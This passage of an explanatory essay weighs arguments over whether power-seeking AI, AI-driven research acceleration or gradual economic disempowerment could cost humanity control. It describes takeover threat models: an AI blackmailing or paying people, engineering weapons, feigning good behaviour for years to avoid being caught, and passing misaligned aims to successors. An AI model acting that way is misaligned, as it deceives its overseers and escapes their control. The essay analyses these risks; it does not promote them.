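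Step 6 is conceptual and moral, since someone who expected the AI systems to create a wonderful world might not regard human disempowerment as a catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Resources help with many goals roughly by definition, but we need evidence to tell whether trained AI systems pursue goals consistently enough to seek resources.

### Can multiplication make a risk look too small?

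Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low, partly because of the method. Someone who is unsure about six steps and gives each a 50% chance will get an overall probability of 1.6%, whatever the subject. With three steps, the same person would get 12.5%. Soares calls this the "multi-stage fallacy" in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

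The steps may also share a cause. Suppose that the world is equally likely to handle AI competently or incompetently. In a competent world, each of two steps towards disaster has a 10% chance, and in an incompetent world each has a 90% chance. The chance of both steps happening is then 41%, the average of 1% and 81%. Multiplying the overall 50% chance of each step would give only 25%, because the second step's chance should rise to 82% once the first is assumed to have happened. Soares doubts that people raise the probabilities of later steps nearly enough.

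A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would together create a risk of about 14%. Carlsmith describes his figure as a lower bound for this reason, although he doubts that the missing routes make up as much as half of the total risk from power-seeking AI.

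Soares gave the steps in a three-step version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. With six steps he got about 69%, which he took as a sign that the method had lowered even his own estimate. He also showed that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires all three of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If their chances are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

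Carlsmith replies that the conditions for survival may not all be necessary. If humanity would certainly survive when all of them hold, and would still have a 50% chance when some fail, the chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 61%. Multiplying probabilities can therefore overstate a danger as easily as understate it. The objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as a ceiling, but most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about the individual steps. Carlsmith's estimates for the three-step version were 65%, 35% and 20%.

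### The case for near-certain doom

In 2025, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky put the pessimistic case to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally. They do not think superhuman AI is inevitable, but they expect it to kill everyone if anybody builds it with anything like current methods.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's argument begins with how little developers understand the AI they build. Engineers design the training process, but the billions of weights it produces are about as hard to read as a plant's DNA. So developers can reward friendly behaviour, but they can't directly make an AI want to be friendly.

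Evolution favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but it did this by giving them a taste for sweetness. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but contains no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from the rule that survivors have more children. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might develop a strange preference that earns approval during training but has nothing to do with human welfare once the AI has more options.

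Very few of the preferences a highly capable AI could have would be best satisfied by a world full of thriving people. The rest would give it a reason to use land, energy and materials for something else. It could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy the habitat of orangutans because they want the land.

Finally, they argue that we would lose the conflict. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a very strong program, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They consider the outcome of a conflict with superhuman AI a similarly "easy call", even though no one can foresee the details. The AI would not need a body at first, because it could pay or blackmail people to act for it. They mention a language model with an account on X that asked for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its followers' donations.

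The argument is stronger because developers may not get a second try. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but nobody could study a failure that permanently took control away from people. Soares, writing as So8res (2022) in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, concludes that humanity survives only if several things all go right. Researchers would have to foresee every lethal problem, companies would have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and no rival could be allowed to spoil the result. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

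### Could training produce aims that are good enough?

Evolution is an imperfect comparison because it had no foresight. Soares himself raises the possibility that it could have made people care about spreading their genes if it had watched for differences between that aim and what they wanted, and had designed environments to correct them. AI developers can try to do both, so Carlsmith doesn't see evolution as especially strong evidence of how hard the problem is to avoid when people are deliberately trying. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems won't kill you if you don't train them to.

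Thorstad adds that modern language models already understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more experiments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, already far from the best model, and it rejected the plan because the aim of curing cancer was to save lives.

That is a good answer to the fear that AI will follow instructions too literally, but a weak one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry that an AI could understand what people want and not care. A model's reply to a hypothetical question is also little evidence of how it would act if it really had the power.

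A better reply is that an AI's aims don't have to match ours in every respect. It could want odd things and still be safe if it reliably refused to harm people and let them correct it. In an essay on *Joe Carlsmith Audio*, Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, a much wider range of motivations would be acceptable than the pessimists' argument assumes, though developers would still have to ensure that the AI behaved safely in situations they could not test beforehand.

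### Would an AI have lasting goals at all?

An AI with no lasting goals would have no reason to gather power for later. Carlsmith suggests that an AI could also carry out impressive plans in one area without planning anything like taking over the world. His example is a squirrel, which hides nuts for the winter but doesn't do everything else that might help it survive.

Soares argues that a system able to design something complicated that works in the real world has to concentrate its thinking on what will bring about the result, which already amounts to planning towards an objective. The agents of 2026 partly support this argument, since they can pursue a goal through tasks that would take a person many hours. Still, pursuing a goal until a task is done is different from wanting something for years, across many tasks and many copies of the agent. An agent that stops caring about a software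 project once it delivers the code has little reason to secretly build up money.

This reply could become less convincing if companies build AI systems with memory and long-term aims. A system would need both to run a business for years, and customers may well want one that can.

### Does intelligence bring power?

The comparison with chess assumes that the two sides start equal. Even the best chess program will lose if it starts with few enough pieces. An AI would start with people in control of its electricity, its hardware and nearly all the world's weapons, and it might also face other AI systems working for people.

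Greater intelligence does not always bring control over less intelligent beings. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. New technology often requires laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments, so thinking faster does not speed everything up equally. In a comment on So8res's post, the blogger titotal complained that the post assumed an early rogue AI would almost certainly win, without listing that assumption among its premises.

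Soares sees thinking as the main bottleneck. He argues that an AI that understood biology well enough could order the necessary materials online and have people assemble microscopic machines that would kill everyone at once. Carlsmith finds it much harder to explain how a sudden takeover could happen without such machines, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking ability. Nobody has shown that an AI could build the machines this way, so this scenario can't justify near-certainty about a takeover. Engineered diseases and hacking are less speculative, because people already use biology and computers to do harm.

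Society might also respond before the worst happened. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and to lead to recalls, laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. Soares expects people to waste any warning. He points out that governments have not managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though its benefits are doubtful and only a handful of academics defend it. AI has far richer defenders. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but he thinks a disaster with tens of millions of deaths would change people's minds.

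His hope depends on dangerous systems failing early, while people can still stop them. A system with long-term aims might instead behave well for years after its release, because an open attempt to gain power would not yet be worth the risk of being caught.

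## Could AI research done by AI outrun human control?

AI research done by AI could outrun human control, but the evidence does not yet show that it will. AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and in one careful test it planned experiments more efficiently than human experts. Nobody has shown that these gains alone can keep AI progress accelerating.

AI research matters more to forecasts of catastrophe than any other occupation because its product can help to make the next version of itself. Automating translation would make translated documents cheaper without bringing the next translation program any sooner, whereas automating AI research could let each improvement speed up the one after it. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 co-authors warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026)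 that this could compress years of progress into months. They point out that better chips also help engineers to design chips, but new hardware takes years to manufacture. A company can put a better model to work on its own research almost at once.

It could also run a great many copies. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on work of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and it leaves out the chips the AI researchers would need for their experiments.

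### From Good's machine to the singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make.

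In 1983 the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge called the result a singularity, comparing it to the centre of a black hole because the world would pass beyond human understanding. Klainerman traces today's warnings of extinction back to Vinge's essay.

For decades, no system existed on which to test the idea. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes a small experiment that anyone can now repeat. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could. The AI carried out every step from that one request, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several and measured the results. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so this was not self-improvement, but it does show that AI can do the routine steps of training a model without help.

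### When does each improvement speed up the next?

Good's argument leaves out one possibility. A better machine does research faster, but the next improvement may also be harder to find.

Suppose that each doubling of AI capability doubles the speed of research, and that each doubling needs $k$ times as much work as the one before. Time is work divided by speed, so each doubling takes $k/2$ times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the results are:

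| | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 12 months | 18.8 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 12 months | 29.3 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 3.8 years | 10 years | 33 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable. With $k = 1.5$, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into $12/(1-0.75) = 48$ months. Nobody expects infinite capability, so the model must stop describing reality before then. With $k = 2.5$, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. So proof that AI can do research would not be enough to predict an explosion.

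Chan and colleagues use a more general version of this model. From historical data on three areas of AI research, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.5. Software improvements alone have recently doubled the efficiency of training every 4.5 months or so. If that is the length of the first doubling, nine doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

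Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation starts from the moment AI has taken over all AI research, which has not happened, and it assumes nothing else slows progress. The 76% is also very uncertain. The underlying study, by Ho and Whitfill, estimates the "returns to research effort", a number that is above 1 when $k$ is below 2. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. With the paper's average figure for how quickly ideas get harder to find, 0.38 corresponds to a $k$ of about 3, and progress would slow sharply.

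Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting paper authors over a period when computing power was also growing fast. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the added computing power, which would make an explosion look more likely than it is. They also left out improvements made after the first stage of training, which biases the result the other way.

### Chips, waiting and people

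A company can copy an AI researcher, but it can't copy the chips needed to train models, which is how researchers test most ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Such an explosion may still be possible if small experiments remain a good guide to large models. They consider the question open.

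Some steps also take a fixed time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that capability can grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the time from one model to its better successor shrinks towards zero. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If no doubling in the $k = 1.5$ column could take less than three months, the limit would apply from the sixth doubling on, and ten doublings would take 4.3 years instead of 3.8. Capability would still be growing sixteenfold a year by the end. Ord's result rules out the most extreme version of the singularity, but a much slower process could still be too fast for governments.

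Tasks that still need people could be a tighter limit. If AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/100} \approx 9.2$$

times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise that above 10. The remaining 10% might shrink as AI improves, but Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

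These limits make it difficult to tell from the outside whether an explosion has begun. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a test similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that gain that remains after review, failed experiments and other delays, and $\sigma$ is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. Gains compound from one generation of models to the next if the value of the expression is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

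Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 15%, but only half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 10% harder. Then $R$ is 0.75. If the company reorganises its work so that 80% of the gain survives, $R$ rises to 1.2, even though the model hasn't improved. Slow progress is therefore poor evidence against an explosion. Fast progress is also poor evidence for one, because more money and chips can produce it too.

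### What the companies report

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. A more relevant figure is the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

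These are large changes in a few months, but they show how much work AI does, and an explosion depends on how much that work speeds up progress. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. If writing code rarely held research back, this increase could make little difference.

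### Can AI plan research as well as an expert?

Researchers use the word "taste" for judgment about which problems deserve work, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight open-ended tasks for *TasteVal*, which tested the last two kinds of judgment. The tasks were in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A person or an AI model described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent always carried it out, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

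Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best result set the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 gets a rating of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. Since December 2025, the best models' ratings have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

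Recent models reach a good solution much sooner, but their final solutions are not improving any faster than before. Measured against the experts' results, the quality of those solutions has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Faster research is of limited use to the feedback loop if it soon stops finding anything better.

The tasks also suited AI because each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the rating of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts the model was compared with had been able to see the score. Models were also worse than experts at recognising when an improvement was due to luck. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the result varied, and later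 ignored any improvement smaller than that.

There is less evidence on how well AI can choose what to study. Anthropic built a separate test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the test's answer on which proposal is better an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, where guessing would score 50%.

### A sudden drop in OpenAI's errors

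A second piece of evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

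Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because the scaling curves that Kaplan and colleagues measured flatten out, so if computing power grows at a steady rate, each year's fall should be a little smaller than the last.

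Something therefore changed at OpenAI in early 2026. It could have been a better training method, more computing power or both, and we can't determine which from the loss figures, or how much AI contributed. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, played a part in the company's pretraining insights, but that part could have been large or small. The data cover only 13 models from one company, few of them from after the change. One lucky discovery by people could produce a steep drop in loss that later levels off. If AI is speeding up its own development, the drop should get steeper with each new generation of models.

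Pachocki, who also signed the September warning, thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.7. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.7 in less than five months.

### Klainerman's case against an explosion

Klainerman accepts that AI can improve parts of itself. AlphaEvolve, for example, has proposed changes to algorithms used to train its own language model. He compares this with research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but can't assemble them into something that keeps itself alive. A reaction that works alone may fail when another compound is present. Similarly, AI might do every step of research under human direction and still be unable to keep the whole process going.

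Klainerman's deeper objection is that AI works towards a measure of success that people supply. He asks what measure could have led from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's general relativity, which required new concepts. Mathematics also advances through new concepts. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but Évariste Galois explained why, with a theory that transformed algebra. Klainerman expects that, for the foreseeable future, AI will produce results like Abel's and people will supply the new ideas, including those that AI itself needs.

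TasteVal gives him some support. An AI model classified 540 of the final solutions that models had submitted, along with about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the successful solutions combined known methods.

However, the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Perhaps 40 hours of computing is too little for a real invention. Much of the work that improves AI may also be possible without one, in which case a system that combines known ideas quickly could speed up progress a great deal.

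AI research also has a measure of progress that physics lacked. A company can tell from pretraining loss within days or weeks whether a change has helped, but Newton's successors had no score to show whether they were getting closer to relativity. This weakens Klainerman's objection as an argument that self-improvement can't start, though the objection is still a good reason to think that self-improvement might not last. In Burtsev's model, progress within one approach becomes harder until gains stop compounding, and only a new approach can restart them. If people had to supply that approach, the explosion would pause. AI might by then be far more capable than any human expert at most tasks, or only slightly better than it is today.

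Chan and colleagues agree with Klainerman that AI does not yet contribute enough for progress to sustain itself. They think newer systems are probably approaching that level, based on trends that Klainerman doesn't examine in detail. These trends make their warning reasonable, but the five-week figure depends on too many untested assumptions to serve as a forecast.

### How people could lose their grip on the process

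Humans could lose control of AI research well before it progressed ten times faster. If a company's staff can properly check 1,000 research decisions a week and AI begins to make 10,000, the company can leave nine-tenths unchecked, slow down while its rivals don't, or have AI do the checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved the "oversight gap". Automation could also narrow this gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves. But researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

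A misaligned model that helps train its successor could also pass on its aims, and the successor could do the same. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from systems that are only moderately dangerous. Carlsmith's hope that small failures will come first and prompt people to act depends on that chance.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample can't represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers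 at the leading companies.

They most often raised concerns about concentrated power and rapid progress made in secret. Seventeen of the 25 thought companies or governments would increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves. A company with such a system gains more by using it than by selling it to competitors, although it also needs revenue to pay for its chips. If the 17 are right, an intelligence explosion could be under way before anyone outside the company knew.

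### What counts as self-improvement?

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group asked to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the suggestions differed so much because the members were imagining different things.

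AI research done by AI is already happening if the term includes people using AI to build the next model faster. If it applies only when nobody is involved, a company could avoid the label by having an employee approve every step, even if that employee no longer understood what the AI was proposing. Conitzer doubts that people would often overrule a superhuman system, since even experienced judges tend to defer to simple programs that label a defendant "high-risk".

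The outcome is just as unclear, and Conitzer knows of no good argument for expecting one result over another. The process might stall and leave somewhat better AI. If it took off, it might produce a much stronger version of today's systems, still confined mostly to computers, or AI that builds and runs its own factories but reasons in ways people can follow. Conitzer also considers AI whose concepts are beyond us, so that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would help against AI confined mostly to computers but would do little against AI whose concepts we can't grasp.

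Some people at the companies hope to have AI do the alignment research as well. Conitzer thinks some help from AI is sensible, but if people hand over the research completely, building the AI that does it would be their last piece of alignment work. They would have to get it right without a clear idea of what that AI needed to protect them from.

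## Could replacing human labour by itself cost humanity its control?

Replacing human labour could weaken most people's influence over their governments and economies, but that alone would not make humanity lose control. People would also have to lose the votes, property and legal rights they have whether or not they work, with no realistic way to regain them. The more likely danger is that a small number of people end up ruling everyone else.

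Replacing human labour could cost humanity its control even without a misaligned AI or an intelligence explosion. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this risk "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. According to the summary of the idea in *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, governments and economies respond to people because people do most of the work that keeps them going. A hospital that needs nurses has to pay them, and a government that lives on income tax does better when its citizens are healthy and educated. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, these reasons to look after people would weaken or disappear.

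### How people could lose influence without a fight

Wages give people a say in what the economy produces, because companies make what people with money want to buy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the argument, describes the argument's economic part as people losing both their jobs and their role in economic decisions. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine go further in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think much of the economy could eventually consist of AI companies, energy suppliers and data centres trading with one another, with little need for ordinary customers.

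Political influence may depend on the same work. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues in an interview on the EA Forum that democracy spread through competition between states, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power had better armies and more productive economies. If machines can produce and fight instead, that advantage disappears. Liberal democracy did emerge around the time of the Industrial Revolution, but so much else changed then that the timing is weak evidence for his argument.

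*Memetic Capture* (2026) points out that people can tell when they lose a job or a vote, but would find it harder to notice losing influence over culture, because culture shapes what they want. If AI produces most stories, songs and news, and this shifts people's loyalties, they may feel that they have simply changed their minds. Elections and consumer boycotts would then offer little protection, because both depend on people objecting. This problem is real, but it also makes the claim hard to test. Religion, advertising and television have always changed what people want, so a shift in tastes after AI arrives would not by itself show that people had lost control.

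Each loss could speed up the others. Suppose a government comes to get most of its revenue from AI companies and spends less on universities. Fewer graduates can then compete with AI, so employers automate more, and AI companies pay an even larger share of taxes. These companies can also afford more lobbying, while citizens who get their news from AI may see little reason to object. People could lose power this way without anyone intending it, if each company and official simply does what benefits them at the time.

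The process would probably start with people using AI rather than AI working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. The danger is that these teams will outcompete other workers on cost while making choices that don't reflect the values of people working without AI, though following an AI's advice is not necessarily a problem.

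The whole chain also requires AI to keep improving, and *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment take this for granted. Recent progress makes the assumption more plausible, but AI would still have to become much better at physical work and at dealing with people before it could replace nearly everyone.

### A job, but not a living

Many economists doubt that people could ever run out of useful work, because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than another worker or machine would. Even someone who is worse than a machine at every task has a comparative advantage in some of them.

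In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith imagines an AI that can use a certain amount of computing power to provide a medical appointment worth $1,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 of value if the AI did electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000. It is better for the AI to do the engineering and the doctor to see the patient, for a total of $2,200, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

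The example leaves open how much the doctor earns. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that once AI can do a job, the wage can't stay above the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. The doctor's appointment is worth a fifth of the AI's, so a fifth of the computing power could replace it. If that computing power became cheaper, the most the doctor could earn would change as follows:

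| Price of the computing power | Cost of replacing the doctor for an hour | Most the doctor can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 | $1 |

The doctor has a job in every row, but the wage in the last row is too low to live on at today's prices. Barnett (2025) makes this point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Comparative advantage means that people gain from trade, but they may not gain enough to buy food.

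Smith doubts that computing power would become so cheap compared with what it can produce, because a richer society would keep finding valuable uses for it. Restrepo also expects wages to stay above zero. In his model, AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, yet total wages never fall below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Workers' share of national income still shrinks towards zero as computing power grows, so nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a milder version of this result, in which more AI raises wages but raises output faster.

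By one rough measure, Restrepo's end point is a long way off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform at least $8 \times 10^{24}$. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing power at about $10^{22}$ operations a second in 2025. That power would have to double about ten times to match all human brains on the low estimate, and about 20 times on the high one. The same paper argues that some physical work might take so much computing power that people would keep doing it indefinitely and retain a share of income.

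But Restrepo's zone without AI would need farmland and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land for their stables became more valuable for other purposes. Smith accepts the comparison with horses and would limit how much land and energy data centres can use.

Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output to show the effect of a fixed resource such as land:

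$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Here $L$ is labour, whether human or AI, $K$ is capital such as factories, $W$ is land and $A$ is the level of technology. The wage is the output that one more worker adds. If labour and capital both grow by a factor $s$ and land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by $s^{-c}$. With $c = 0.1$, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves wages, and technology that doubles productivity would offset this. But if factories and railways grow more slowly than the number of AI workers, wages fall much further. With $a = 0.6$, a thousandfold increase in labour alone cuts them by 94%.

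Barnett thinks new technology could keep wages up for many years, but not for ever. In January 2025 he guessed that human wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He stresses that this need not make people poor, because they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. They would then depend on someone else's willingness to pay.

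### What happened in oil states

Some governments already rely on income, usually from oil, that requires little work from their citizens. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have similar effects, which they call the "intelligence curse".

Oil harms democracy most reliably by keeping existing autocracies in place, and there is less evidence that it topples democracies. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, considered 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or when they later became independent. None with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy.

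Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for democracies that become rich through AI, but not for people living under dictatorships.

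Some autocrats share the money too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. (*Position* lists Oman among the oil states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

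Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that Oman's rulers were generous because the threat of rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s gave them a reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with advanced AI would feel the same pressure, because surveillance could find rebels early and drones could defeat them. Even if such rulers stayed generous, good living conditions would be poor evidence that people were in control, since Oman's people gained hospitals without gaining the power to replace the sultan.

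The comparison with oil may overstate or understate the danger from AI. According to Ross, researchers don't agree on how oil strengthens autocrats, the effect seems to date only from the 1970s, and other minerals don't appear to have it. If all that mattered was whether a government needs its citizens' taxes, a large income from copper should do similar harm. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the wider argument, also doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so crucial. On the other hand, oil states still need people as soldiers, officials and engineers, and have to plan for the oil running out, whereas a state that ran on sufficiently capable AI would have neither constraint.

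### Votes and property without work

Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend a great deal on them and politicians are reluctant to cut that spending. Pensioners vote, own homes and savings, and have a legal right to a pension. So people can keep a lot of influence after employers stop needing them.

But pensioners have decades of work and taxes behind them, and they live among working people, including soldiers and judges, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. We have no example of a society in which hardly anyone works and everyone still has a say. Votes and shares also give people power only if officials act on election results and courts enforce shareholders' rights.

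Wider ownership would help replace lost wages. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens* raises the question, about similar proposals for oil, of why an elite that benefits from the money would give it up. The answer may depend on timing. *Position* argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. Voters can insist on this more effectively while most of them still work and pay taxes.

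Giving everyone a personal AI to negotiate for them might also help. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that this probably wouldn't be enough, because millions of assistants with different goals would struggle to coordinate against large companies and states. It concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to preserving their power.

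### Ruling without soldiers or officials

Every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. A single refusal rarely stops a coup, but a ruler who needs only ten loyal people can choose them much more carefully.

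Making AI obedient does not remove this danger, because the more reliably an AI follows its owner's instructions, the fewer people the owner needs to persuade. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, but someone would have to stop the people in charge from removing that training.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies, a group that includes the United States, India and Germany, will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two. Experts who gave higher numbers cited AI's usefulness for surveillance, censorship and repression.

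Under such a regime some people would still be in control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could become concentrated among owners, executives and officials as other people's work loses its value. But it argues that Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to think these few would also lose control, unless their AI were misaligned. It treats AI-assisted coups as more worrying, because they would leave even fewer people in power.

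Competition is the best reply to this objection. Mowshowitz asks how anyone could stop countries and companies from using AI wherever it gets better results. A president who insisted on understanding every decision might fall behind a rival who didn't. However, leaders already rely on advice they can't check, and they can change course if they accept the losses that follow. For humanity as a whole to lose control this way, either those losses would have to become too great for any leader ever to accept, or the AI would have to resist.

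### Signs that people are losing control

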